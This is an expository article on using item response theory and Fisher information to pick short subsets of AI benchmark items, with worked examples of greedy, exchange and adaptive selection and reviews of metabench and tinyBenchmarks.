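# Choosing a few benchmark items by Fisher information: how short a test can be, and whether item parameters from past AI models hold for stronger ones

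## What do difficulty, discrimination and Fisher information mean for an AI benchmark?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for tests. Each model assigns every question a few numbers, such as its difficulty, and every test-taker a position on an ability scale, then uses these to calculate the probability of a correct answer. Exam boards use IRT to build and score tests such as the GRE and the SAT. Over the past decade, researchers have applied it to AI benchmarks, the collections of questions or tasks that developers use to compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item.

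The motive for shortening a benchmark is largely that running a large model on thousands of items costs money and time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) lists that cost as a problem, along with wrong answer keys and saturation, where many models score near the maximum. Some of the money and time also goes to items that barely distinguish between models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. They dropped 188 items that had no usable answers or on which every model got the same result. Many of the remaining items were ones that nearly every model passed or nearly every model failed.

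An item that every model passes does not separate any two models, but it is less obvious which of the other items are most informative about a particular model. In a thought experiment from *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021), a third of a benchmark's items have difficulty 0 to 1, a third 2 to 3 and a third 6 to 7, and the current leader has ability 4. A challenger with ability 5 is better, but the benchmark has no items in the range where the difference would show. The challenger cannot reliably take first place until its ability passes 6.

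### From exams to language models

The mathematics comes from human testing. Frederic Lord worked out much of the theory in the early 1950s at the Educational Testing Service, and the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. In the late 1950s, Allan Birnbaum developed the logistic formulas used today. He set them out in full in Birnbaum (1968), *Some Latent Trait Models*, a chapter of Lord and Melvin Novick's textbook. One of the larger data sets he cited had 3,000 examinees and 90 items.

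Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) brought the method to language processing in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, with people as the test-takers. They took 180 sentence pairs from a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Nearly a thousand crowd workers answered each pair. They estimated the item parameters from those answers and placed a single neural network on the resulting human scale. Rodriguez and colleagues instead used AI systems as the test-takers. They fitted IRT models to the answers of 161 systems from the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Their data covered 11,873 items and 1.9 million answers, about seven times as many answers as in Birnbaum's example.

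### The response matrix and three models

The data form a response matrix with one row per AI model and one column per item, where 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one. The models' abilities and the item parameters are latent. Calibration infers the item parameters from the answers of a set of source models. Three item response theory models dominate the literature, and *Scalable Learning of Item Response Theory Models* (Frick, Krivošija and Munteanu, 2024) describes how each generalizes the one before. In all three, θ is an AI model's ability and P is its chance of a correct answer.

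| Model | P | What varies between items |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (1PL, or Rasch) | 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))) | difficulty b |
| Two-parameter (2PL) | 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) | difficulty b, discrimination a |
| Three-parameter (3PL) | c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) | difficulty b, discrimination a, guessing floor c |

All three are S-shaped curves in θ. In the 1PL and 2PL, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The slope of the 2PL curve at that point is a/4, so with a = 1.5, an extra tenth of a unit of ability raises the chance of passing by nearly four percentage points. In the 3PL, the curve never falls below c, and the chance of passing at θ = b is halfway between c and 1. For a four-option question with c = 0.25, that is 62.5%.

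Papers define a and b differently, so their published values can't always be compared directly. Frick and colleagues write the exponent as aθ − b, which makes their b an intercept, and difficulty as defined here is b/a. Birnbaum multiplies a by 1.7 to keep the logistic curve within 0.01 of the older normal curve, so his values of a are smaller by a factor of 1.7.

Items seem to differ in discrimination, which the 1PL does not allow. Birnbaum examined data from 3,805 people on five tests and calculated, for each item, the correlation between passing it and the total test score. Those correlations varied at least five times as widely as sampling error would explain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of their eight AI benchmarks, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discriminations on all eight. The Bayesian information criterion,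 which penalizes extra parameters heavily, still favored the 1PL on seven. They attribute this to the penalty on hundreds of additional parameters when the data come from only about 170 models. That seems right, but it also suggests that discrimination estimates for individual items may be unreliable with so few models.

The case for a guessing parameter is weaker. In the same comparison, the 3PL improved the fit on only one benchmark, by the more lenient Akaike criterion, probably because the automatic judge there was lenient. But all eight benchmarks score free-form answers, where blind guessing rarely succeeds. On a multiple-choice benchmark, a model that guesses blindly still scores at the chance rate. Hofmann and colleagues nevertheless use the 2PL for several multiple-choice benchmarks, and most work on short tests does the same.

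### What the parameters mean when the test-takers are AI models

The zero point and unit of the ability scale are conventions. Birnbaum shows that we can stretch or shift the scale freely until we fix the curve of one item, and that statements about other items have empirical content only after that. The usual choice is to give the calibration population a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lalor and colleagues explain that an ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above that population's average. A model two standard deviations above the average source model passes an item with b = 2 half the time.

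Difficulty here is measured for a particular set of AI models, so an item with a high b may be easy for people. The value of b also doesn't show why an item is hard. An obscure fact, a long calculation and an ambiguous question can all have the same b. The meaning of "ability" depends on how answers are scored. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues score a refusal as the correct answer on benchmarks of harmful requests, so a high θ there means that a model refuses readily.

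Apart from its role in shortening tests, discrimination is the most useful parameter in practice because low values often indicate bad items. If stronger models are no more likely to pass an item than weaker ones, the answer key may be wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed discrimination to be negative, meaning that stronger systems fail an item more often. They then inspected sixty SQuAD items by hand, ten from each of six groups, and found far more errors among items with negative discrimination. The sample is small and the annotators agreed only modestly. Hofmann and colleagues provide firmer evidence from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in which other researchers had already marked the faulty items. Random 100-item tests contained 0.75 mislabeled items on average, compared with 0.01 in tests of the same length that favored informative items, and hence high discrimination.

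### Estimating a model's ability

Once calibration has fixed a and b, estimating the ability of a new model is a one-dimensional problem. Write u = 1 for a right answer and u = 0 for a wrong one. The likelihood of the whole answer pattern is the product over items of P where the model was right and 1 − P where it was wrong. In the 2PL the derivative of its logarithm with respect to θ takes a very simple form:

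Σ a(u − P)

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes this sum zero. At that θ, the observed score Σ a·u, which weights each right answer by the item's discrimination, equals the expected score. Birnbaum concludes that this weighted score holds all the information about θ in the answers, and the difficulties do not enter it. When all models take the same items, a right answer to a hard item therefore adds no more to the score than a right answer to an easy one with the same a. Hofmann and colleagues write that a correct answer to an easy item affects the estimate differently from a correct answer to a hard one, but this is true only when models take different items.

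Maximum likelihood gives no finite ability estimate for a model that answers every item correctly. The common remedy is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which adds a prior belief about θ, usually a standard normal distribution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use this method. The prior keeps the estimate finite, but when a model passes every item, the estimate reflects the prior and the length of the test. For example, if all items have a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model that passes ten out of ten gets a MAP ability of about 1.48, and one that passes twenty out of twenty gets about 1.82, though the true ability of either model might be 2 or 6.

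### Fisher information and the standard error

Fisher information measures how strongly the answers can be expected to pin down θ. Formally, it is the expected square of the derivative of the log-likelihood. For one item in the 2PL that derivative is a(u − P). The only random part is u, which has mean P and variance P(1 − P), so the information of the item is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

Under the 2PL, an item's Fisher information is greatest when θ = b, where P is one half and the information is a²/4. For other response curves, Rodriguez and colleagues give the general formula, which is the squared slope of the curve divided by P(1 − P). Guessing reduces the information under the 3PL. With c = 0.25, an item at θ = b yields 0.15a², 40% less than the 0.25a² under the 2PL.

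Information adds across items. The derivative for a whole test is the sum of the terms a(u − P). If answers are independent once ability is given, the cross-products average to zero when one squares the sum, and only the separate item terms remain. The total is Σ a²P(1 − P). The standard error of the ability estimate is then

SE(θ) = 1 / √(total information)

Halving the error therefore takes four times the information. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so it is rough for very short tests. It also assumes that a and b are known exactly, although they are always estimated.

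Birnbaum reached the same quantity from the width of confidence intervals. For any way of scoring a test, he defined information as the squared slope of the expected score divided by the score's variance. We can use this definition to calculate how much information plain accuracy loses. Suppose a test has two items whose difficulty matches a model's ability, one with discrimination a = 0.5 and one with a = 2. Weighting the answers by discrimination gives an information of 1.06, while counting correct answers gives 0.78. Counting therefore loses about a quarter of the information even before the test is shortened.

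An item gives most of its information about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. The table shows this for two items with difficulty b = 0, one with discrimination a = 1.5 and a steeper one with a = 3. The last column gives the number of items like the first that a test would need for a standard error of 0.3.

| Ability θ | P (a = 1.5) | Information (a = 1.5) | Information (a = 3) | Items needed (a = 1.5) |
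|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 110 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 455 |

Twenty well-placed items give as much information as 110 items that are two units too easy. The steeper item is four times as informative as the flatter one at its own difficulty, but only about a fifth as informative at θ = 2. Rodriguez and colleagues call this the bandwidth-fidelity dilemma. An item can measure a narrow range of ability well or a wide range poorly.

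An item is therefore informative only for models near a certain ability. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion. They simulated a model in training whose ability rose steadily from −7 to +7 and computed every item's information along the way. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard by the end. Choosing items by Fisher information thus requires at least a rough estimate of the model's ability beforehand.

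### The two assumptions underneath

Everything above rests on two assumptions. The first is the usual requirement, as the psychometrician Hambleton states it, that one dominant ability accounts for performance on the items. The second is local independence, which means that once we know a model's ability, whether it passes one item doesn't help predict whether it will pass another.

The first assumption can fail badly for a collection of different benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance between models' abilities on their eight safety benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models with high ability on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so one number cannot describe both abilities. The assumption can also fail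 within a single benchmark. Lalor and colleagues found three factors in their sentence pairs, one for each answer label, and had to build separate scales. Hofmann and colleagues tried one scale across six benchmarks, as well as statistical models with several abilities, but got better results by fitting each benchmark separately with one ability. Fitting each benchmark separately is probably the sensible default for choosing items, though those results don't prove that each benchmark measures one thing.

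Item information can be added up only if the items are locally independent. If a twenty-item test consists of ten items and a near-copy of each, the formula counts twenty items' worth of information when the test has about ten, and the reported standard error is too small by a factor of 1.4. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that current AI systems violate this assumption systematically. They argue that models react to phrasing, formatting, distracting details, sampling settings and the surrounding context, so their errors follow patterns instead of being the random noise the theory assumes. For instance, a model that mishandles one answer format will fail the items that use it, whatever their difficulty. Some of this can be checked. Lalor and colleagues looked for pairs of items whose answers stayed related after accounting for ability. They removed items this check flagged, along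 with poorly fitting items and items with low discrimination, and kept 124 of 180. Such checks are easier with a thousand human respondents than with a hundred or so AI models.

### Ability, benchmark score and ranking are different targets

A short test can estimate three things about a model: its ability θ, its score on the full benchmark, and its place in a ranking. Researchers judge the ability estimate by its standard error, the score estimate by the average gap between predicted and actual scores, and the ranking by a rank correlation such as Spearman's or Kendall's, where 1 means an identical order.

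If the 2PL were exactly true, ordering models by θ or by expected full score would give the same list, because the expected score is the average of P over all the benchmark's items and rises with θ. Observed accuracy can give a different order because it counts every item equally. Jo and Wilson point out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities if their errors fall on items of different discrimination. In a study by Lalor and colleagues, some crowd workers with more correct answers had lower estimated ability than others with fewer.

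The neural network in that study had a lower ability on the items where it scored higher. It was right on 96.5% of the easier entailment pairs, in which one sentence follows from the other, but its ability there was −0.13, slightly below the average crowd worker's. On the harder contradiction pairs it was right only 78.9% of the time, but its ability was 1.78, above 96% of the workers. The entailment items were so easy that almost everyone passed them, so a high score on them was little evidence of high ability.

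The difference between the targets matters most near the top of a benchmark. If every item has a = 1.5 and b = 0, a rise in ability from 2 to 3 lifts the expected score only from 95.3% to 98.9%, so a short test could predict the full score to within two points and still fail to distinguish those abilities. An error of only one point can also change the order of models whose scores lie within half a point of each other, whereas overstating every model's score by five points leaves the ranking unchanged.

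In real data, too, a test can rank models well without predicting their full scores any better than random items would. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the model's earlier answers, with random subsets of the same size. At 50 items, the random subsets predicted the full score as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The adaptive tests still reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of at least 0.90 on seven of the eight, which would have been enough for an evaluator who only wanted a leaderboard.

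## How is a small fixed set of items chosen?

With a fixed subset, every model takes the same short test. The evaluator picks the items once, using the source models' answers, and anyone can reuse the list. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and compares ten representative fixed-subset methods. Five of the ten group similar items into clusters and take one item from each. None of the ten selects items by Fisher information, which only adaptive tests use in that comparison. But several groups have built fixed subsets using Fisher information, and the basic selection rules need only the item parameters and the source models' abilities.

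Every rule for choosing items is a shortcut, because a benchmark has too many subsets to check them all. One with 10,000 items has more than 10^241 subsets of 100. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) classifies finding the subset that best reproduces the full score as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

### Four rules based on information

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested the first three rules below on six safety benchmarks. They fitted the 2PL to the source models, estimated each model's ability from all its answers, and calculated every item's information at each of those abilities. The fourth rule comes from *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024).

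1. Total information: add up each item's information over all the source models, sort the items by this total, and take the top k.
2. Greedy selection: start with an empty test. At each step, work out for every unused item what the sum of the source models' standard errors would be with that item added, and add the item that makes the sum smallest.
3. Greedy selection within difficulty quartiles: divide the items into four equal groups by difficulty, and let the groups take turns. Each time, add the item from that group that most lowers the summed standard error.
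4. Best item per ability bin: divide the ability scale into quantiles, and in each one take the unused item with the most information, provided it exceeds a minimum.

A small example shows how the first two differ. There are two source models, with abilities −1 and +1, and three items.

| Item | a | b | Information at θ = −1 | Information at θ = +1 | Total information | Summed standard error if used alone |
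|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 3.45 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 4.76 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 4.76 |

Suppose the test has room for two items. Greedy selection takes A first, because B and C each measure one model well and the other barely at all. It then adds either B or C, which are equally good second items, and the summed standard error falls to 2.43. The best pair is B and C, with a summed standard error of 1.93. Greedy selection can't reach that pair because it starts with A and never removes an item.

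The cruder ranking by total information also picks B and C here, but only by luck, because it doesn't account for what the test already covers. Suppose the benchmark has a second item with the same parameters as B, and C has a discrimination of 1.9 instead of 2. The two items at b = −1 now have the highest totals, so both are chosen. They give very little information about the stronger model, and the summed standard error is 3.37, compared with 1.98 for B and C.

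Greedy selection avoids this kind of waste. One more unit of information lowers the standard error from 1 to 0.71 for a model with one unit, but only from 0.33 to 0.32 for a model with nine, so greedy selection tends to add items for the models the test measures worst.

Spagliardi and colleagues compared greedy selection with ranking items by total information on six real benchmarks, and they report results at two test lengths for each. They held out ten models at a time and correlated those models' abilities on the short test with their full scores. Greedy selection matched or beat the ranking at both lengths on all six benchmarks. The largest gap was on a set of adversarial dialogues from Anthropic, where 51 greedily chosen items gave a rank correlation of 0.87 and the 51 items with the highest total information gave 0.68.

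Choosing items by difficulty quartile made a large difference only on SafetyBench, where it raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.84 at 68 items. On the other five benchmarks, it changed the correlation by at most 0.06, sometimes for the worse. SafetyBench's item parameters were probably poorly estimated, because only 19 models were available to calibrate its 11,435 items. A rule that forces some spread of difficulty may be less affected by estimation errors.

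Spreading items across difficulty levels is better justified when the goal is to predict the full score. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), on agents that do software engineering, reports that maximizing information alone tends to pick tasks that are too hard and too similar, which makes predictions of full scores worse. Its solution resembles the third rule, except that each difficulty bin supplies tasks in proportion to its size, so a bin with 40% of the benchmark's tasks supplies 40% of the test.

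Some evaluators skip the IRT fit and use pass rates. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) keeps every task that between 30% and 70% of the tested agents pass, because p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, is largest near one half. This takes little computation, but it treats all tasks as equally discriminating. It also centers the test on the average tested agent, so it drops tasks that only the best tenth of agents pass, which are more useful for comparing strong agents. The filter can also leave too few tasks. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, only four tasks fell within the range.

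All four information rules tend to select items whose discrimination the calibration has overestimated, because information grows with the square of discrimination. The chosen test is therefore less precise than its calculated information suggests.

### Exchange search

In the three-item example, swapping A for C corrects greedy selection's mistake. Exchange search looks for such swaps systematically. It is a form of coordinate descent in which the coordinates are the k places on the test.

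1. Start from any k items, such as the greedy selection or a random subset.
2. Empty the first place and hold the other k − 1 items fixed.
3. Try every unused item in the empty place, and keep whichever item, including the old one, gives the best value of the objective.
4. Do the same for each of the other places in turn, then return to the first.
5. Stop after a full cycle without a change.

The search starts with items A and B. Replacing A with C lowers the summed standard error from 2.43 to 1.93, so the search makes that swap. Replacing B with A would then raise the sum, so B stays. The next cycle changes nothing, so the search stops at B and C, the best pair.

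Because information adds across items, trying a swap only requires subtracting one item's information and adding another's for each source model. With 10,000 items, 100 places and 100 source models, a full cycle takes about 100 million of these updates, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The search must end because every accepted swap improves the objective, so no subset can come up twice, and the number of subsets is finite. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) proves that a similar search over training data also ends, and that its result is never worse than the starting subset.

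The exchange search may still miss the best subset because it can stop at a local optimum, where no single swap helps but a larger change would. Suppose the benchmark contains B, C and two copies of A, each with a discrimination of 1.6 instead of 1.5. Greedy selection takes both copies of A, for a summed standard error of 2.36. Swapping either copy for B or C raises the sum to 2.39, so the exchange search makes no change. Swapping both copies for B and C at once would lower it to 1.93.

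Statisticians who choose variables for regression models face the same problem. *Fast Best Subset Selection* (2018) uses the term "swap inescapable" for a solution that no permitted swap can improve. *Scalable Subset Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (2025) explains that a search stalls more easily when variables are highly correlated, because many competing sets then have similar values. Benchmark items are often correlated in this way too. In those papers, "coordinate descent" means adjusting one regression coefficient at a time, and swaps are a separate step for escaping its local optima. The usual precautions are to run the search from several random starts and keep the best result, or to allow swaps of two items at once, which takes far longer.

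Exchange algorithms have been standard since the 1970s in optimal design, the branch of statistics that chooses measurements to estimate a model's parameters as precisely as possible. Fedorov's exchange algorithm considers every swap of a chosen measurement for an unchosen one and makes the best one. A later variant goes through the chosen measurements one at a time and swaps each for its best replacement. The procedure above does the same with items. The objectives are also closely related. A-optimality, a common one in optimal design, minimizes the sum of the squared standard errors.

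An exchange search can optimize any quantity it can compute for a subset. For short tests, the two obvious candidates are the summed standard error and the error in predicting full scores. To calculate the prediction error, an evaluator splits the source models into two groups, uses one group to fit a formula that predicts the full score from the subset, and measures the formula's error on the other. Minimizing this error targets the full score directly, but every trial swap requires a new fit. After thousands of swaps, the subset will also be overfitted to the second group, so an unbiased estimate of the error requires a third group that the search has never used.

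The standard error is also more useful for anyone expecting stronger models, because it can be calculated at any ability, including one above the best source model's, whereas prediction error can only be measured on models that exist. But the calculation depends on accurate item parameters, and those of the hardest items may be poorly estimated because few source models will have passed them.

Published exchange searches on AI benchmarks seem to be rare. The clearest example is in *ChartAct* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,440 questions about interactive charts, each posed in two environments. *ChartAct* used results from eight cheaper models to choose 300 questions per environment for models that were too expensive to run in full. The search aimed to minimize a weighted sum of four differences between the subset and the full set: each model's accuracy, the gaps between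 models, the spread of difficulty and the mix of chart types. A greedy pass built the first 300, choosing at random among the eight best candidates at each step to avoid getting stuck early. The search then tried random swaps, kept those that reduced this sum, and stopped after 25,000 trials or 5,000 failures in a row.

For the eight source models, the average error in accuracy was 0.06 percentage points in one environment and 0.13 in the other, and the ranking did not change. This is weak evidence about new models, because the search chose the 300 questions to match the scores of those eight, and a close match is easy to find with so many questions to choose from. The search may also have stopped early, since 300 chosen and 1,140 unchosen questions allow 342,000 swaps. More importantly, the three expensive models took only the short test, so nobody can check their estimates. One of them,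 Claude Opus 4.7, scored 84.5% on average, while the best source model scored 66.0%.

ChartAct's objective does not involve Fisher information. Spagliardi and colleagues minimized the summed standard error but stopped after the greedy pass. An exchange search with that objective would be easy to add, though it isn't clear how much it would improve the subset. In a large benchmark with many similar items, the greedy subset may already be close to the best one.

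### Target information curves in human testing

Exam boards have chosen items by computer for decades, and they seldom aim only for as much information as possible. *A Model and Heuristic For Solving Very Large Item Selection Problems* (Swanson and Stocking, 1993) describes the task at the Educational Testing Service, where pools held 300 to 5,000 items and a test had to meet 50 to 300 requirements. A mathematics test might need two to five geometry items, a fixed number of items that call for abstract reasoning, and no item that gives away the answer to another.

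The standard method gives each item i a variable x that is 1 if the item is on the test and 0 if not. The requirements then become sums with limits:

- Length: Σ xᵢ = k.
- Content: for each property, such as "geometry", the sum of xᵢ over the items that have it must lie between a lower and an upper limit.
- Precision: at each of several chosen abilities θ, the sum Σ Iᵢ(θ)xᵢ must lie between a lower and an upper limit.

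The precision limits form a target information curve. The target might be a high peak at the pass mark for a licensing exam, or a broad plateau for a general aptitude test. Cor, Alves and Gierl point out in *Automated Test Assembly* that these equations can be linear because information adds across items, so standard optimization software can search for the best combination. The summed standard error can't be minimized directly this way because it isn't linear in x. A common substitute is to maximize the lowest point of the information curve. In the three-item example, this also selects B and C, whose lowest value is 1.07, compared with 0.41 for A and B.

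Swanson and Stocking give two reasons for the upper limit on information. Different editions of an exam should measure equally well, and without a limit the first editions would use up the best items. Both reasons apply to AI benchmarks if an evaluator wants several interchangeable short tests, for example because items leak into training data.

When there are hundreds of requirements, often no test satisfies them all, so Swanson and Stocking treat them as goals. They give each goal a weight, and the computer chooses items to minimize the weighted sum of the shortfalls and excesses. They argue that this is closer to how test specialists think. For example, a specialist may insist on exactly one science passage but tolerate one geometry item too many.

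Content requirements probably matter for AI benchmarks too, since a test whose items are chosen only for information may neglect whole topics. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built separate 25-item fixed tests for refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, with a quota for each benchmark. The truthfulness test's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.73 with their ranking on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. When they spread the same number of items across all eight benchmarks in one test, the correlation fell to 0.60.

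### metabench

Metabench was the largest early use of Fisher information to shorten AI benchmarks. Kipnis and colleagues posted it in July 2024. They used public results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, which gave them 152 million answers from 6,875 models to 28,632 items across six benchmarks: ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They processed each benchmark separately, in four steps.

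First, they removed items that more than 95% of models passed and items whose results barely varied or barely correlated with the total score. Second, they drew 10,000 random subsets of 350 items and kept the one that best predicted the full score on validation models. This reduced the number of parameters, which made the later IRT fit more stable. Third, they fitted the 2PL, the 3PL and a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling below 100% for even the strongest test-takers. Fourth, they applied the rule of one item per ability quantile. An automatic search chose the number of quantiles, the minimum information and the IRT model, balancing prediction error against test length.

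The selection kept 739 items, 2.6% of the original number, with 58 to 237 per benchmark. For test models not used in the selection, a flexible regression predicted the average score across the six benchmarks with a root mean squared error of 0.8 percentage points. The average error for single benchmarks was 1.5 points.

Item selection accounts for only part of the accuracy. Predicting each benchmark's score from the ability on that benchmark alone gave an average error of 1.86 points. Using all six abilities in the regression reduced the error to 1.5 points, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Random subsets of the same length were also competitive. When only the benchmark's own ability was used, the chosen items beat all 10,000 random subsets on HellaSwag and MMLU, but only 55% of them on TruthfulQA.

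The second step also left the information rule only 350 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 items to choose from, and that cut did not favor items with high Fisher information. Each quantile contains the same number of source models, so the bins are narrow where models are common and wide at the extremes. As a result, few items are chosen specifically for the strongest models. The test models were a random tenth of those on the same leaderboard, with a similar spread of scores, so the main result does not show how well the test would work for much stronger models.

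### tinyBenchmarks and its score estimators

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) also fits an IRT model to past answers, but uses it to choose a small set of items that represents the whole benchmark rather than to maximize information. The IRT model gives each AI model several abilities, and gives each item one discrimination per ability plus a number related to difficulty. An item's numbers serve as its coordinates, so items with similar demands lie close together. K-means clustering then divides the benchmark's items into as many clusters as the test will have items. The test includes the item nearest the center of each cluster, weighted by the share of the benchmark's items in that cluster.

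Clustering can produce a very different test from selecting items by Fisher information. Suppose nearly every model passes 40% of a benchmark's items. An information rule would skip these items because they hardly help to measure ability. Clustering would include a few and give them a combined weight of about 0.4, because they represent 40% of the score. If a new model fails easy items, the clustered test might detect it.

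The simplest estimate of the full score is the weighted average of the answers. Maia Polo and colleagues add two estimators that use the IRT model. The first, p-IRT (performance-IRT), estimates the new model's abilities from the short test, predicts its chance of passing every item it did not take, and combines the two. For a benchmark of N items,

p-IRT = (number of right answers on the short test + sum of predicted P over all other items) / N

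For example, suppose an AI model takes 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items and gets 80 right, and the IRT model predicts that it would pass 70% of the other 900. Its estimated score is (80 + 630)/1,000, or 71%. The actual answers have only a tenth of the weight in this estimate, and on MMLU, with 100 of 14,000 items, they would have less than a hundredth. Because the estimate depends almost entirely on predictions, the parameters of the items left out of the test matter as much as those of the items on it.

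If the IRT model fits badly, p-IRT is biased, and a longer test does not necessarily cure that. The weighted average has little bias but varies a lot from one small selection of items to another. The second estimator, gp-IRT (generalized p-IRT), mixes the two:

gp-IRT = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

λ = B² / (s²/n + B²)

Here n is the number of items on the short test, s² is the variance of single answers, and B is the estimated bias of the IRT predictions. To estimate B, the researchers fit the IRT model to some of the source models. They estimate the abilities of the remaining models from half of the items, predict those models' scores on the other half, and average the absolute errors. For clustered items, they divide s² by 4 because they assume a clustered selection is less noisy than a random one.

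Suppose a model passes 70% of items, which gives a variance s² of 0.21, and that B is 0.03 and n is 100. Then λ is 0.3 for random items, so most of the weight goes to p-IRT, and 0.63 for clustered items. If the weighted average in the example above is 74%, the combined estimate with clustered items is about 73%. As the test gets longer, λ rises toward 1 and the estimate relies more on the actual answers.

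With 100 items per benchmark, the best versions of the method estimated scores to within about two percentage points on average. This held for MMLU, the Open LLM Leaderboard, the HELM suite and AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers. Maia Polo and colleagues also clustered items directly by which source models had passed them, without an IRT model. That worked about as well on ordinary models. On 40 models specialized in areas such as code, biology or finance, however, its error grew noticeably, while clustering by IRT parameters lost only a little accuracy. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also clusters items by IRT-style parameters, but uses only six real source models and adds artificial ones created by majority vote among the six.

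A short test of either kind can at best reproduce the benchmark it came from. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, compared benchmark rankings of models with a helpfulness ranking from a reward model, which predicts human preferences. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the correlation with the helpfulness ranking was only 0.15 for the full set of benchmarks, 0.20 for metabench and 0.15 for tinyBenchmarks.

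Choosing items and choosing an estimator are separate decisions, and comparisons that change both at once are hard to interpret. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested ways of choosing 32 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, with nine agents. An IRT-inspired method had an average error of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for random tasks spread over difficulty levels and 4.4 for the method the paper adopted. But the IRT-inspired method predicted scores from a one-parameter model fitted to eight agents, while the adopted method averaged the results on the chosen tasks. The IRT-inspired method's larger error could come from its tasks, its predictions or both. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of a commercial agent that changes over time, handles this better by comparing three selection methods and two score estimators separately.

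## How does an adaptive test choose items for each model?

A fixed subset gives weak and strong models the same items, so every model gets some that are too easy or too hard to be informative. An adaptive test avoids this by choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers, a method education researchers call computerized adaptive testing. It needs the same calibrated parameters as a fixed subset, but it can draw on the whole benchmark.

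### The loop

1. Start with a prior belief about the model's ability, usually a standard normal distribution, so that the first estimate is 0.
2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate.
3. Give the model the item with the most information and score the answer.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
5. Stop if the test has reached its budget or a target standard error. Otherwise go back to step 2.

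The table follows one model through four rounds with a pool of five items. It uses MAP estimates, and the standard error includes one unit of information from the prior.

| Round | Estimate before | Item chosen | Information | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A (a = 1.5, b = 0) | 0.56 | right | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.49 | B (a = 1.8, b = 1) | 0.66 | right | 1.08 | 0.69 |
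| 3 | 1.08 | C (a = 1.6, b = 2) | 0.39 | wrong | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.96 | D (a = 1.2, b = 0.5) | 0.33 | right | 1.12 | 0.60 |

In round 2, item D's difficulty almost matches the estimate, but D would give only 0.36 units of information because it discriminates less well than B. The wrong answer in round 3 barely lowers the estimate, since the model had only a 19% chance of passing C. The test never selects the fifth item, E. It has the highest discrimination in the pool (a = 2), but its difficulty is −1, so it would add only 0.06 units at the final estimate.

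Some adaptive tests estimate a model's ability with the mean of the posterior distribution, called the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate, instead of the peak, which MAP uses. Like MAP, EAP gives a finite estimate when the answers so far are all correct or all incorrect, which often happens in the first few rounds. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses EAP to test models on medical questions.

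### When to stop

If every model gets the same number of items, some ability estimates will be more precise than others. Stopping at a target standard error makes the estimates about equally precise, but some models then need more items. A standard error of 0.3 requires 1/0.3², or about 11, units of information. After four rounds, the model above has 2.8, including the prior. An item like B whose difficulty exactly matches the model's ability adds 0.81, so eleven more of those would be enough. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take about 120 instead of eleven.

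Hofmann and colleagues based the target standard error on the differences they wanted to detect, stopping the test once the error fell below the average ability gap between neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. For OLMo1-7B, a small open model, this took around 20 HellaSwag items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through.

### Separating selection from scoring

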